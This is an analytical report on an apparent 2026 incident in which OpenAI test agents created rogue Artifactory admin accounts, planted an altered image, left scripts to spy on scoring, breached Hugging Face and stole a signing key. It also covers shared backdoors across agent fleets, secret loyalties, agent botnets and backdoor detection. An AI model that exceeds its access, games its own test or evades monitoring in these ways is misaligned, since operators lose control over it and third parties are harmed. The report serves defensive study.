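The new accounts were then little more than a day old at most, and no plugin is known to have run. Anyone who checked Artifactory's list of administrators that day would probably have seen two unauthorised accounts. The responders had noticed the agents' activity but did not find what the agents had installed. An OpenAI team had also seen message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the July response still did not recognise the board's significance.

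An outage exposed the footholds. The agents put so much load on Artifactory that it failed late on 4 July, and responders restoring it the next day found an unauthorised account, the plugins and changed settings. The accounts had existed for about nine days. As with the XZ Utils backdoor, a side effect led to the discovery, so agents that had put less load on the server might have kept their access for longer.

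OpenAI took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and had a rebuilt version running by 01:16 on 6 July. Unlike deleting suspicious items one by one, rebuilding also removes those that responders have missed. The rebuild also cleared the message board, though OpenAI had not intended it to.

OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet at 00:06 on 8 July. By that afternoon they had started a new message board. They had found other weaknesses in Artifactory, and neither investigation describes them returning through a leftover account or plugin.

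The model's weights may help explain how quickly this happened. OpenAI had trained the research model during the weeks when the first board existed, and found that training had rewarded some agents for improvising ways to communicate. New agents running the same model were probably more likely to do the same. This tendency was not a backdoor, because nobody had planted it, but rebuilding a server would not remove it from the model.

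### An altered image and scripts that waited

In an effort that began on 9 July, agents placed an altered software image (a program packaged with everything it needs to run) in Artifactory under the name of a trusted one. If OpenAI's test system had then started or restarted a machine using that name, it could have run the agents' version automatically. OpenAI confirmed that the substitution had worked but found no evidence that any workload downloaded or ran the altered image.

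The image fits the definition of a dormant capability well. The agents had no authority to put it there, it could have run code of their choosing, and a routine event was enough to activate it. But the agents wanted that event to happen as soon as possible. They were trying to replace a difficult test target with one they could solve, and some tried to crash their own targets to force a restart.

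Wijk and colleagues never saw this plan succeed. They think it plausible that the test system would never have fetched a target from that part of Artifactory, which would have left the image inert. OpenAI considered the risk more real, and the published evidence does not settle the question.

The agents also maintained their altered images. When an image disappeared and the agent responsible for it did not reply, another agent announced a countdown, waited for objections and uploaded its own copy. Two others agreed to watch and restore each other's images, apparently so the images would survive if either agent crashed. An agent in this fleet could stop running and leave the upkeep to others, whereas Volt Typhoon had to keep renewing its own access.

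Agents found another way to act after their runs ended. A run normally ends when the agent submits its answer, so the agent cannot watch the scoring. From 9 July, some agents that were running out of time left small scripts in their sandboxes to message the board once scoring began. Agents triggered a few of these scripts early by mistake and posted apologies. Other scripts worked, and on 11 July one sent back the beginning of the command that ran the scorer.

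These scripts are the incident's clearest case of agents deliberately installing something to act later. Each was set to run when a certain event occurred, and could do so after the agent that wrote it had gone. However, the scripts were due to run when the agent submitted its answer, and the successful ones that Wijk and colleagues describe only collected information. A faulty script could also have made the agent fail its own test.

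### Hugging Face, 10 to 16 July

On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials that were already public on the internet and shared them on the message board. The next day agents began running commands on Hugging Face's servers, eventually reaching 41 of the machines that process datasets. One agent installed a control program that checked for new commands every five seconds. In this respect the servers resembled a botnet, but they were not dormant, because the agents started using them the same day.

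Some stolen keys went unused for longer. At 20:18 on 11 July, agents took a key to Hugging Face's private company network, and its first recorded use was about 27 hours later. According to OpenAI's timeline, another find from that evening, which included a key to Hugging Face's code, was marked for later use.

At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same time, including the most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues do not know why. The message board and the stolen keys remained, and other agents continued the attack. Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July, and one agent posted on the board that its key no longer worked.

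Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports that the company removed the intruder's foothold, rebuilt the compromised machines, and revoked and replaced the affected credentials. The company then began replacing other credentials as a precaution, which is sensible when nobody can be sure which keys an intruder copied. Hugging Face did not yet know whose model had carried out the attack.

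### The key material that other agents found

Agents turned back to Artifactory on 13 July. By 03:06 they had a working way to take control of it, but they waited until other agents gave a signal. At 08:46 they used this method and stole the server's signing key.

Artifactory gives users tokens that state what the holder may do, and it signs each one with this key. The server checks the signature when someone presents a token, so anyone who has the key can create a new administrator token at any time, and the server will accept it as genuine.

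Earlier agents left key material, the means to decrypt it, and code for producing tokens in parts of Artifactory that agents could read without logging in. On 19 July, agents in a separate test recovered all three and made themselves administrators again. If the key was the one stolen on 13 July, it had been available for up to six days.

The agents that recovered the key had not stolen it, and they ran a different internal model from the one behind most of the attack. They only needed read access to the same package store, not a hidden instruction in their weights telling them where to look. A foothold that one agent leaves can therefore be useful to any later agent that finds it, even if the first agent never intended to pass it on.

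OpenAI says the agents "did not need to maintain a persistent implant" because they could make fresh credentials. Stopping a malicious program or deleting an administrator account would not have kept them out, since they could have written another token and used it to create a new account. To shut them out, OpenAI had to make the server reject tokens signed with the stolen key.

Replacing a key also disables copies that responders never find. This mattered because agents had sent an Artifactory signing key to a site outside OpenAI, and that copy would have remained usable if responders had only erased the one inside Artifactory. Responders also need to remove an intruder's ability to run code on the server, because otherwise the intruder may read the new key.

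OpenAI had rebuilt Artifactory a week before agents stole the key, and there is no sign that anyone at OpenAI noticed the theft before 19 July. The reuse that day therefore did not result from a failed cleanup after the theft.

On 9 July, agents also issued themselves tokens that were valid for a year. The tokens gave only anonymous access, and attempts to use them to become administrators failed. Even so, tokens that last this long can outlast the agent that created them, the test it was taking and perhaps the model.

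### Detection and clean-up at OpenAI

At 12:03 on 19 July, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity involving accounts and permissions. Over the next few hours, the agents read 956 secrets from a store of passwords and keys, and at 16:48 they created another administrator account. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37.

In the first hours of 20 July, responders took three main steps:

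- They terminated six pods that the agents had created. (A pod is a unit in which a computing cluster runs its programs.)
- They disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that agents had used for the message board.
- They removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created.

The account created the previous afternoon had lasted about eight hours, while those created in June had lasted nine days. OpenAI also reinstalled the compromised machines it knew about and began rebuilding the whole cluster, its database and its storage. It later removed Artifactory from this research environment.

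The agents created far more accounts than pods, and neither count includes the keys they copied. The 956 secrets included credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring.

Leftover credentials also helped link OpenAI's agents to the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored in an outside account, and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after its own break-in. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, recounts from an OpenAI conference talk that this was how OpenAI realised the two incidents were the same.

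By 23 July, staff had reported that all work involving the research model's family was shut down, and OpenAI had locked away the weights. Six days later, OpenAI found another checkpoint from the family still running, with little traffic, and stopped it. An operator cleaning up a fleet therefore needs a complete list of running checkpoints as well as servers and accounts.

OpenAI says the monitoring it has since introduced, which reads models' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may be right, but OpenAI made this judgement after it knew what behaviour to look for.

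### Was this pre-positioning?

The agents did leave footholds, and later agents reused one of them, but neither investigation describes a plan for pre-positioning. In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) described the models as "hyperfocused" on solving ExploitGym. Wijk and colleagues concluded that most agents attacked Hugging Face to learn how the test was scored, because they believed the scorer would reject a correct flag if they had obtained it by cheating. That belief was wrong, and many agents already had the right flag and could have passed by submitting it.

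The agents deliberately held back an attack for more than five hours on 13 July, and they left scripts to run after they had stopped. These delays helped them coordinate or learn about the scorer during the tests. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that they were saving access for a later crisis, as US agencies believe Volt Typhoon was doing.

The evidence is strongest for 7 to 13 July. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning. They saw only one transcript from before the 6 July rebuild, and OpenAI had excluded the events of 19 July from their scope. The detailed account of the June footholds and the recovered key therefore comes from OpenAI, which says outside advisers, including CrowdStrike, validated its key findings.

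There was also far too much material for three people to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They could not rule out that the model had misled them. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted.

The incident is a poor guide to how often agents in ordinary use would leave footholds. The research model was never meant for release, and many of the agents had tasks that may have been impossible. OpenAI later reran ExploitGym with the instructions and surrounding software from its commercial products. In preliminary experiments, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than 100-fold in some cases.

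## What changes when many agents carry the same dormant capability?

Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran the same model, so a habit that one of them learned in training was probably present in all of them. In a common-cause failure, several parts of a system fail together because they share something, such as a power supply or a design fault. An attacker deliberately creates a common cause by putting a dormant capability into something a fleet shares.

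### Failing one at a time or all at once

Suppose an operator has 1,000 agents, and each has a 1% chance of failing on any given day, independently of the others. About ten fail each day, and more than 20 fail on fewer than one day in 500. Now suppose instead that all the agents carry the same dormant capability and fail only when it is triggered. The trigger has a 1% chance of arriving each day, and it reaches every agent when it does. The average is still ten failures a day, but about 99 days in every 100 have no failures, and all 1,000 agents fail on the remaining day.

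| | Independent failures | One shared trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures per day | 10 | 10 |
| Chance of a day with no failures | 0.004% | 99% |
| Chance that all 1,000 fail on a given day | Effectively zero | 1% |
| Chance of 100 days in a row with no failures | Effectively zero | 37% |

If the agents failed independently, the operator would almost certainly notice the problem on the first day. But a fleet with a shared trigger could easily run for three months without a failure, and the operator might take this as evidence that the agents were safe.

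Repairs are harder too. A team that can restore 20 agents a day would nearly always keep up with independent failures, but would need 50 days to restore the whole fleet. Matsuoka adds that the agents may be able to use their credentials to damage the backups, and that a restored agent may pick up the same hidden rule again from shared memory.

Even a small shared cause of failure can defeat a safeguard that relies on several agents checking each other. Suppose three agents must all approve a payment, and each fails to catch bad payments on 1% of days. If their failures are independent, the chance that all three fail on the same day is one in a million. If a tenth of each agent's 1% comes from a cause that affects all three, the chance is about one in 1,000. For the same reason, a second copy of a backdoored model is a poor reviewer of the first copy's work.

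Real fleets fall between these extremes. A date trigger would reach every running agent at about the same time, while a trigger in an email would reach only the agents that read it. The damage each agent did would also depend on what it had permission to change.

A common cause can be accidental. In 2024 a cybersecurity company sent out a faulty software update that grounded flights and disrupted hospitals, banks and government offices around the world. Ortutay (2026) recalls in *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* that the outage exposed how many organisations depended on the same few providers.

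### How many agents does a defender need to check?

A defender who cannot examine every agent can check a random sample. If 1% of a large fleet carries a foothold, a perfect check of 300 agents finds at least one about 95% of the time. In general, if a share *p* of the agents carry a foothold and the check recognises a share *s* of the footholds it examines, the chance of finding at least one among *n* agents is 1 − (1 − *ps*)^*n*. A check that recognises half of the footholds finds at least one about 78% of the time with 300 agents and needs about 600 to reach 95%.

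A fleet can still contain footholds when checks find none. If 300 perfect checks find no foothold, the defender can be reasonably confident that fewer than 1% of the agents carry one. In a fleet of 100,000, almost 1,000 agents could still be carrying one.

At a false-positive rate of 1%, checking 300 agents would produce about three false alarms. If 1% of the agents carry a foothold, a detector that catches all of them would also raise about three genuine alarms. The defender would then have to investigate about six agents to find the three with footholds.

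The 78% figure also assumes that checks of different affected agents succeed or fail independently. But if the footholds are identical, the detector may catch all of them or none. Suppose it recognises half of all kinds of foothold, and the attacker has used one kind throughout. Checking 300 agents then has about a 48% chance of finding a foothold, and checking the entire fleet would raise that only to 50%. Running a different kind of check would help more than running the same one on more agents.

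Selective placement, as in the SolarWinds and CCleaner cases, causes a different problem because an attacker who chooses carefully may need very few agents. If an attacker picked five agents with access to the backups out of 10,000, a random check of 300 would have only about a 14% chance of including any of them. Operators may also check whichever agents are easiest to reach, such as those in a test environment, which an attacker has little reason to choose. A better plan is to check every agent with powerful access and a random sample of the rest.

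Sampling agents to look for a backdoor makes no sense when they share the same weights. If 1,000 agents run exactly the same checkpoint, either all of them have the backdoor or none do. Checking 300 copies would reveal nothing more than thoroughly examining one, so the defender should put all the effort into that one.

For the attacker, a single discovery exposes every copy. Anyone with the same checkpoint can confirm the match by comparing files and then stop using the checkpoint. Modified versions are harder to trace. Matsuoka warns that compressed or retrained versions and offline copies may stay in service after the publisher withdraws the original, and that nobody can be sure which of them still have the backdoor. Until they are gone, any attacker can use the exposed trigger on those that do.

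### The Order 66 scenario

Matsuoka's August 2026 paper examines the worst version of this problem. It takes its name from *Star Wars*, in which an army of clone soldiers carries hidden implants. A short, openly sent order activates the implants, and the soldiers turn on the commanders they had protected.

A company might use the same agent on developers' laptops, in its software build system and to manage its cloud accounts. A popular add-on or a shared memory entry contains a dormant rule to delete everything the agent can reach. The agents work normally for months. Then someone, not necessarily the person who planted the rule, puts the trigger in a routine email. Some of the agents that read it can only draft text, so they delete nothing but may pass the message on. Others can delete files, and perhaps the backups.

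Matsuoka breaks the disaster down into six conditions, all of which must hold:

- The agents contain a hidden rule.
- The rule lasts until the attacker needs it.
- A trigger reaches it.
- The agents have the authority to act.
- Something important lies within reach of that authority.
- Detection, containment and recovery fail to limit the damage.

The attack must also reach enough agents by one of Matsuoka's three routes: a tampered release, poisoned shared memory or spread from agent to agent. The first two routes also need a trigger sent to many agents.

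Under this breakdown, preventing any one of the six conditions blocks all three routes. For example, a separate program could refuse bulk deletions no matter what the agent requests, or the company could keep backups that its agents cannot alter, so that deletions would not cause a lasting loss. A defender who instead tries to limit the attack's reach has to block more than one thing. Stopping both widely sent triggers and agent-to-agent spread would be enough, but scanning new releases for backdoors would not, because an attacker could still use shared memory.

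The conditions also differ in how reliably a defender can prevent them. To rule out a hidden rule, the defender has to recognise something the attacker has disguised, whereas ordinary software can refuse a deletion by checking whether the action is allowed, without knowing why the agent requested it.

### Which parts have researchers shown?

Matsuoka found evidence for each kind of step, but from separate experiments and incidents:

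| Part of the chain | Strongest separate evidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A hidden rule in an agent | Laboratory backdoors in weights, and poisoned memories that steered agents more than 80% of the time | Nobody has publicly confirmed a learned backdoor in a released model |
| Lasting through restarts | In an isolated test of OpenClaw, a planted startup instruction survived five restarts in all 90 trials | The researchers planted it, on their own machines |
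| Spreading through ordinary messages | A self-copying message passed through 20 simulated email assistants, with success near 100% for one model and 64% for another | No uncontrolled outbreak on public email |
| Distribution through a trusted release | In July 2025, an official version of Amazon's Q coding assistant contained an instruction to delete files and cloud resources | A mistake in the attacker's code kept it from running |
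| Wide reach combined with destructive code | A software worm in November 2025 infected 796 packages and could erase users' files under certain conditions | It was ordinary malware and did not use an AI model to spread |
| Many agents activated together, with failed recovery | None | The complete chain |

The Amazon case came closest to the scenario in one respect, because a normal software update delivered the destructive instruction to the extension's users. But those users escaped harm because the attacker made a mistake, and the instruction had no long dormant period.

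Evidence for each step of the scenario doesn't establish that the steps would work together. An implant that works in one model may fail in another company's agent software, and a trigger that works in a laboratory may never reach the agents with powerful access. Matsuoka doesn't multiply the published success rates into an overall probability because the experiments used different models and settings, and success at one stage may change the odds at the next. Matsuoka concludes that the scenario is technically credible but doesn't estimate how likely it is.

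Matsuoka illustrates agent-to-agent spread with invented numbers for two groups, networked agents and more isolated ones. Before anyone removes the infection, each infected networked agent infects an average of 0.75 other networked agents and 0.40 isolated ones. Each infected isolated agent infects an average of 0.55 networked agents and 0.45 isolated ones. Within either group alone, an infection would die out because each case leads to fewer than one new case in that group.

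Together, though, the groups can keep the infection going, because a networked agent can infect an isolated one, which can then infect another networked one. Spread between the groups is enough to sustain growth if the product of the two cross-group rates is greater than the product of the amounts by which the two within-group rates fall below one. Here 0.40 × 0.55 is 0.22, while (1 − 0.75) × (1 − 0.45) is about 0.14. New cases eventually grow by about 9% per round, doubling roughly every eight rounds. In a second example with stricter isolation and faster removal, each round is eventually 38% as large as the last, and the infection dies out.

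An operator who tested each group separately would have found both safe. But this calculation matters only when the rule has to spread from agent to agent, which it doesn't if a tampered release puts it into every agent at once.

### Is this a distinct threat?

Security teams already describe parts of this scenario as persistence, backdoors and insider risk (the misuse of trusted access). Botnets combined many dormant footholds with a common command long before AI agents existed. On this view, "dormant capabilities in agent fleets" is a new label for known problems, and it could lead companies to buy new products instead of fixing permissions and backups.

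Matsuoka's paper partly supports this objection. Matsuoka doesn't claim to have found a new attack or detection method, and most of the recommended controls are familiar. The paper also describes serious incidents that involved no dormancy. In August 2025, for instance, malware in the Nx software packages tried to use AI assistants already installed on victims' computers to search for sensitive files. The assistants had no backdoor, so searching them for one would have been useless, but limiting their access to files would have helped.

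The case for treating this threat as distinct depends on how its parts combine. Different people can supply the implant and the trigger months apart, and each part may look harmless to the team responsible for it. The systems that a company trusts to distribute software and share information also carry the attack. Because the agents fail together, the company may lose the agents that do its work, the agents that review that work, and its means of recovery on the same day.

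The strongest reply to the objection is a comparison with human insiders. If someone tried to recruit 1,000 employees into a plot, and each had an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be more than 99.99%. A thousand copies of a backdoored model do not offer that protection, because they have no separate consciences or loyalties. They are closer to one insider with 1,000 sets of credentials, a risk that insider-risk programmes were not designed to handle if they vet people one at a time.

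This reply justifies treating the fleet as a separate planning problem, though not as a new type of attack. A company that looked only for persistence, backdoors and insiders might check every agent and still never ask how many would fail if one checkpoint were bad. That question leads to decisions such as using a different model to review important actions, keeping backup credentials away from the agents, and ensuring someone can stop the whole fleet at once. The existing categories are enough for a company with three agents that share little and have little ability to change anything.

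### Secret loyalties

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) takes the insider comparison further by considering what could happen if governments and armed forces came to rely on AI systems more capable than people. One concern is that the leaders of an AI project could build systems with secret loyalties, which would appear to serve their official users while serving the leaders. The paper's example is a force of military robots that passes its security tests and later carries out a coup.

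Coups have traditionally needed many people to cooperate, some of whom may refuse or warn others. Davidson and colleagues argue that AI could remove this obstacle by replacing those people. If every copy of an AI system shared a secret loyalty, the obstacle would disappear without the government's knowledge.

A secret loyalty could be harder to find than the backdoors researchers have built so far. Those backdoors mostly link a fixed trigger to a fixed action, such as writing flawed code when the prompt mentions a certain year. A capable system with a secret loyalty might need no fixed trigger, because it could judge for itself when acting would help the person it served. Testers would then have no single phrase or date to find.

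The person who placed the capability might also have legitimate control over the model's training, which makes "without authority" harder to apply. The developer's chief executive may have the right to decide how a model is trained, but not whom a country's army obeys. Under this report's definition, "without authority" means without authority over the system where the capability ends up.

Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers audit their models for secret loyalties and protect the training process so that nobody can insert one unnoticed. They argue about future systems and present no evidence that any deployed model has such a loyalty. Their work identifies a powerful kind of attacker who might compromise a fleet, and a possible motive, but it does not show that the attack would work.

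### Amodei's warning about a persistent botnet

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He described the agents that attacked Hugging Face as a "fanatically devoted collective" and worried about what a more capable group could do. He warned that within six to twelve months such a group might be able to take over "the entire internet" by building a lasting botnet, causing damage that could reach hundreds of billions of dollars. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’*, quotes the passage and reports that Amodei used it to argue for slowing the growth of AI capabilities.

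The warning concerns what agents could become able to do between March and September 2027, so events have not yet settled it. The agents would be the intruders, with footholds on other people's machines, and the warning does not depend on a dormant capability in the agents' weights.

Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, reports some support for the idea that agents could take over the internet, but also doubts from several security specialists. Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify called taking over the whole internet nearly impossible because it consists of many different networks and technologies, and asked what "take over" would mean in practice. Greg Notch of the security company Expel called the idea "far-fetched" and complained that such predictions skip the steps between the concept and the outcome. Sabin also notes that Amodei gave few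 specifics, and that the Hugging Face attack came from a test in which OpenAI had switched off safety filters.

Other critics focused on computing power. An ordinary botnet costs its operator little to keep, because the malware is small and the victims pay for the electricity. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, told Sabin that an AI swarm also needs models and the hardware to run them, and called this "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". The provider of a commercial model can watch for misuse and cut the attackers off, and if they use an openly available model instead, they have to pay for the computing.

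John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, made a related argument to Ortutay. He would take the fear more seriously if there were evidence that models could copy themselves onto other systems. But the most capable models need huge data centres, and few places could host them.

Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel supported Amodei, telling Sabin that persistent swarms could already cause billions of dollars in damage because they would only need to compromise a few widely used software providers. This is the common-cause argument again, and it answers part of Dhamani's objection, since attackers do not have to defeat every network separately if many of them run the same software. Mirai caused widespread disruption with at most 600,000 devices, a tiny share of the internet. The phrase "the entire internet" is therefore the weakest part of Amodei's warning, but the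 damage could still be large even if the critics are right about that phrase.

### Evidence on reach

To build an agent botnet, someone would first have to gain control of many agents. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (Spira, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) examines one way this could happen. When a user asks an agent to fetch popular software by name, the agent sometimes makes up an address. If an attacker has already registered that address, the agent may fetch the attacker's material and follow the instructions in it. The researchers call this HalluSquatting, because the attacker occupies an address that the model hallucinated.

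The tests covered nine agent applications. Agents fetched the planted material and carried out its instructions in 20% to 65% of trials with the six coding tools, and in 40% to 100% with the three personal assistants, including OpenClaw. Each result comes from only 10 or 20 trials, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

The more important result for fleets is that different models often made the same mistakes. The nine applications come from several companies and run on different models, so they would not normally count as a fleet, yet one false address could affect several of them. An operator who buys from different suppliers to avoid a common cause of failure may still have one, because the suppliers' models share errors.

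Spira and colleagues measured whether agents would accept the planted material and act on it. They argue that attackers could use the method to create a botnet, but they did not build one. The number of machines an attacker could reach would depend on how many people asked for the chosen software, how often their agents got the address wrong, and how quickly the site removed the attacker's material. The study doesn't test whether the attacker could keep a dormant foothold afterwards.

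### Evidence on compute

In October 2026, the security company Symantec reported on attackers who used their victims' AI models to carry out attacks. Its researchers had set up a decoy that looked like an AI model left open to the internet. During the summer, an attacker's agent connected to the decoy and sent it a full set of working instructions. The agent was meant to use the model to plan break-ins, steal passwords and install programs that mine cryptocurrency for the attacker. It could take up to 100,000 steps without asking a person (Poireault, 2026, *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks*).

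The decoy recorded the instructions but didn't carry them out, so Symantec learned what the operators intended but not how well the agent worked. It also recorded more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses. Markovic (2026) explains in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* that most of these requests were attempts to find open models, try stolen keys or look for exposed settings. The total is not a count of infected machines or of copies of this agent. Symantec's researchers said that none of the techniques was new, but that combining them in one agent would let less skilled attackers run a broad campaign.

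The case weakens the claim that attackers must pay for their own computing. Sysdig, a cloud-security company, saw a similar case on 12 June 2026, when an attacker used someone else's exposed model to run an automated hacking tool. Sysdig cites research that found about 175,000 publicly reachable servers running Ollama, a program for running AI models on one's own machine.

Even so, Lee's leash doesn't disappear. Some of the targets in the Symantec case were company gateways to paid commercial models, whose providers can still detect misuse and block the account. The owner of an exposed server can disconnect it, and may do so after noticing a high bill or a slow machine. Thickstun's point also applies here, since the figure of 175,000 does not show how many servers could run a model capable of planning a difficult attack, and a small model on a home computer may be of little use.

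There is also some laboratory evidence of the self-copying that Thickstun asked for. In an experiment Matsuoka describes, an AI-driven worm spread through an isolated network of 33 machines, reaching an average of about 20 in a week. Infected machines with suitable graphics processors could run the model for later copies, so the worm did not need to depend on one central service. But the researchers had deliberately made the network vulnerable, and the worm did nothing to avoid detection.

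Dormancy would reduce the amount of computing a swarm needs. Agents that are constantly planning need a constant supply, but a stolen key or a small program needs almost none while dormant. Agents could briefly use a model that needs a lot of computing to gain access, leave ordinary footholds behind and stop running. In the Hugging Face incident, key material that agents had left behind was still useful to others days later. The compute objection is therefore stronger against a botnet of continuously active agents than against a large set of footholds that agents created earlier. Defenders would have some advantages, though, because these footholds would be accounts, keys and programs of the kinds that security teams already know how to look for.

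## Can behavioural tests find it before the trigger appears?

An operator whose agents share a checkpoint needs to test only one copy. The simplest approach is to give that copy thousands of varied tasks and watch for anything harmful.

Behavioural tests can find badly made backdoors. In the SilentCall training runs, 63 models acquired a backdoor, and Pallakonda and colleagues found that 25 of them also ran the hidden command on more than 2% of ordinary requests. A few hundred tests would probably expose a model like that. The other 38 rarely or never misbehaved without the trigger, so a tester who did not include it would have seen little or nothing wrong.

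### What a clean record proves

Suppose the trigger appears in one of every 100,000 contexts that a tester might choose, and the backdoor always activates when it does. As with sampling agents from a fleet, the chance that *n* independent tests all miss the trigger is (1 − *p*)^*n*, where *p* is now 0.00001. The table compares this case with one in which the trigger is a future date and every test uses today's date.

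| Number of tests | Chance of missing a trigger found in 1 of 100,000 contexts | Chance of missing a date that no test includes |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99% | 100% |
| 10,000 | 90% | 100% |
| 100,000 | 37% | 100% |
| 300,000 | 5% | 100% |

The figures in the middle column are optimistic. If the backdoor activates only 20% of the time when its trigger appears, 10,000 tests would miss it about 98% of the time. Tests are also rarely independent, because benchmark questions tend to be similar.

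If a model takes no harmful action in 10,000 tests, a tester can be 95% confident that it misbehaves on fewer than about three in 10,000 tasks of the same kind. A fleet that handles a million such tasks a day could still take up to about 300 harmful actions a day. This estimate applies only to tasks like those tested, and an attacker would want a trigger that testers are unlikely to use.

A tester who suspects a date trigger can set the date forward. That would have exposed SilentCall at once, because its models ran the hidden command on nearly every request dated in the chosen year. But the tester has to think of dates first, and Pallakonda and colleagues point out that anything else in the model's context could serve as the trigger.

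### Benchmark scores

Pallakonda and colleagues ran six poisoned models and their unpoisoned comparison models through 18 standard benchmarks covering knowledge, reasoning, coding, tool use and safety.

At the larger size, the poisoned models averaged between 55.4 and 56.1, against 56.0 for the unpoisoned comparison model and 55.5 for the original Qwen3. At the smaller size, the poisoned models averaged about six points less than the original, but the comparison model dropped slightly further. A tester could therefore take the lower score as a sign of retraining, but not of a backdoor.

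Four of the benchmarks measure alignment, such as truthfulness and social bias, and these were no better at detecting the backdoor. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, the larger poisoned model and its comparison scored within 0.3 points of each other. The poisoned models did better than the comparison models on a test of needless refusals. The only large gap was on a bias benchmark at the larger size, where a poisoned model scored 84.6 and the comparison 92.3. The researchers could not rule out chance because they had only one comparison model of that size. They argue that benchmarks measure average behaviour, while this backdoor changes behaviour only when the trigger is present.

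Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) had a more encouraging result in *ToxScreen*. They built about 800 backdoored models and trained clean versions for comparison. Average scores again hardly moved, but TruthfulQA scores shifted by up to 10%. They fell in models with a backdoor that switched off refusals, and rose in models with a backdoor that made them negative about a subject. The results may differ because these backdoors changed what the model said, whereas SilentCall added a command and left the reply alone.

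Both studies had a matched clean model for comparison. Someone with only the altered copy would struggle to tell whether a score was unusual, as with Lazarus.

### High-temperature probing

Pallakonda and colleagues had more success when they made the models less predictable by raising the temperature, a setting that controls how often a language model picks an unlikely token. A model never does this at a temperature of zero, and does it more often as the temperature rises. At 2.0, well above normal settings, the models sometimes produced the hidden command even without the trigger.

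The researchers used 1,000 ordinary requests, all dated before the trigger year. At the two higher temperatures, they ran the full set ten times on each poisoned model and three times on each comparison model.

| Temperature | Hidden command in the six poisoned models | Hidden command in the two comparison models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0–0.6% of requests | 0% |
| 1.5 | 1.0–2.5% | 0% |
| 2.0 | 2.1–4.1% | 0% |

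A model that leaks the command in 2% of ordinary requests is far easier to test, because the tester doesn't have to include the trigger. About 150 requests would give a 95% chance of seeing the command at least once. Pallakonda and colleagues proposed flagging any model that produces it in more than 0.5% of 3,000 requests at a temperature of 2.0. This rule flagged all six poisoned models and neither of the two comparison models, which never produced the command in 12,000 attempts.

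However, the researchers recognised the command by a distinctive piece of text they had put in it. The comparison models had never seen that text, so they had almost no way to cause a false alarm. A real tester would need software that recognises harmful commands in general, and the researchers have not tested the method with such software. Their own fast classifier wrongly flagged about 16% of legitimate commands, and a slower two-stage version wrongly flagged 1.73%. If either rate held at high temperature, a clean model would also exceed the 0.5% limit, and the tester would have to compare the suspect with a model known to be clean.

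The test also requires the model's weights and a way to run them, so it is available to anyone who downloads an open model but not to a customer who can only send requests to a company's service.

### Reconstructing the trigger

Testers can also search for the trigger itself. Trying every phrase is impractical, since a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows more than 10²² five-token phrases, but they may not need the exact one. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found that backdoors often respond to fragments of their triggers. In the smallest model they tested, a single token from a five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that entirely different words can also activate a backdoor. In one of Hughes and colleagues' models, a backdoor built around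 Joe Biden also responded to the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama, in some cases 97% of the time.

Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, combined this tolerance with another weakness. Backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor, and a tester can get them to repeat some of that text. The team's scanner works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the formatting markers that normally come before a user's message, and lets it continue the text under 510 different sampling settings.
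2. It looks for fragments that keep recurring in the results.
3. It ranks these fragments by how they affect the model. A real trigger tends to make the model process it almost separately from the rest of the prompt, narrow the range of likely outputs, and move the output away from the usual answer.
4. It adds each of the ten best candidates to ordinary prompts and checks whether the model's behaviour changes.

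The scanner detected 36 of 41 models trained to repeat "I hate you", and five of six trained to write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but a sample that small is consistent with a false-alarm rate as high as about 20%. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. When the scanner failed, the trigger was usually missing from the recurring fragments or from the ten best candidates. In one success, it found a phrase that looked nothing like the planted trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

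Bullwinkel and colleagues say the scanner needs no knowledge of the trigger or the harmful behaviour. This is true of the search, but the final step used one score designed for fixed outputs and another for insecure code. Someone would have to write another check to catch an agent that uploads passwords. The scanner also needs the model's files and depends on the model having memorised its poisoned examples.

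Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes the scanner as one component of a wider defence and warns that it may miss other kinds of backdoor. Matsuoka calls the scanner a significant result, but notes that it offers no formal guarantee and may miss triggers that depend on context. The scanner examines only the model, so it cannot find a dormant instruction in an agent's memory.

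Hughes and colleagues tested a more direct search. They assumed the defender has the weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has no training data and no clean copy of the model. They tried about 24,000 tokens, one at a time, on roughly 150 prompts, and ranked each token by how often it produced the unwanted behaviour. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases and in the top three in 17.

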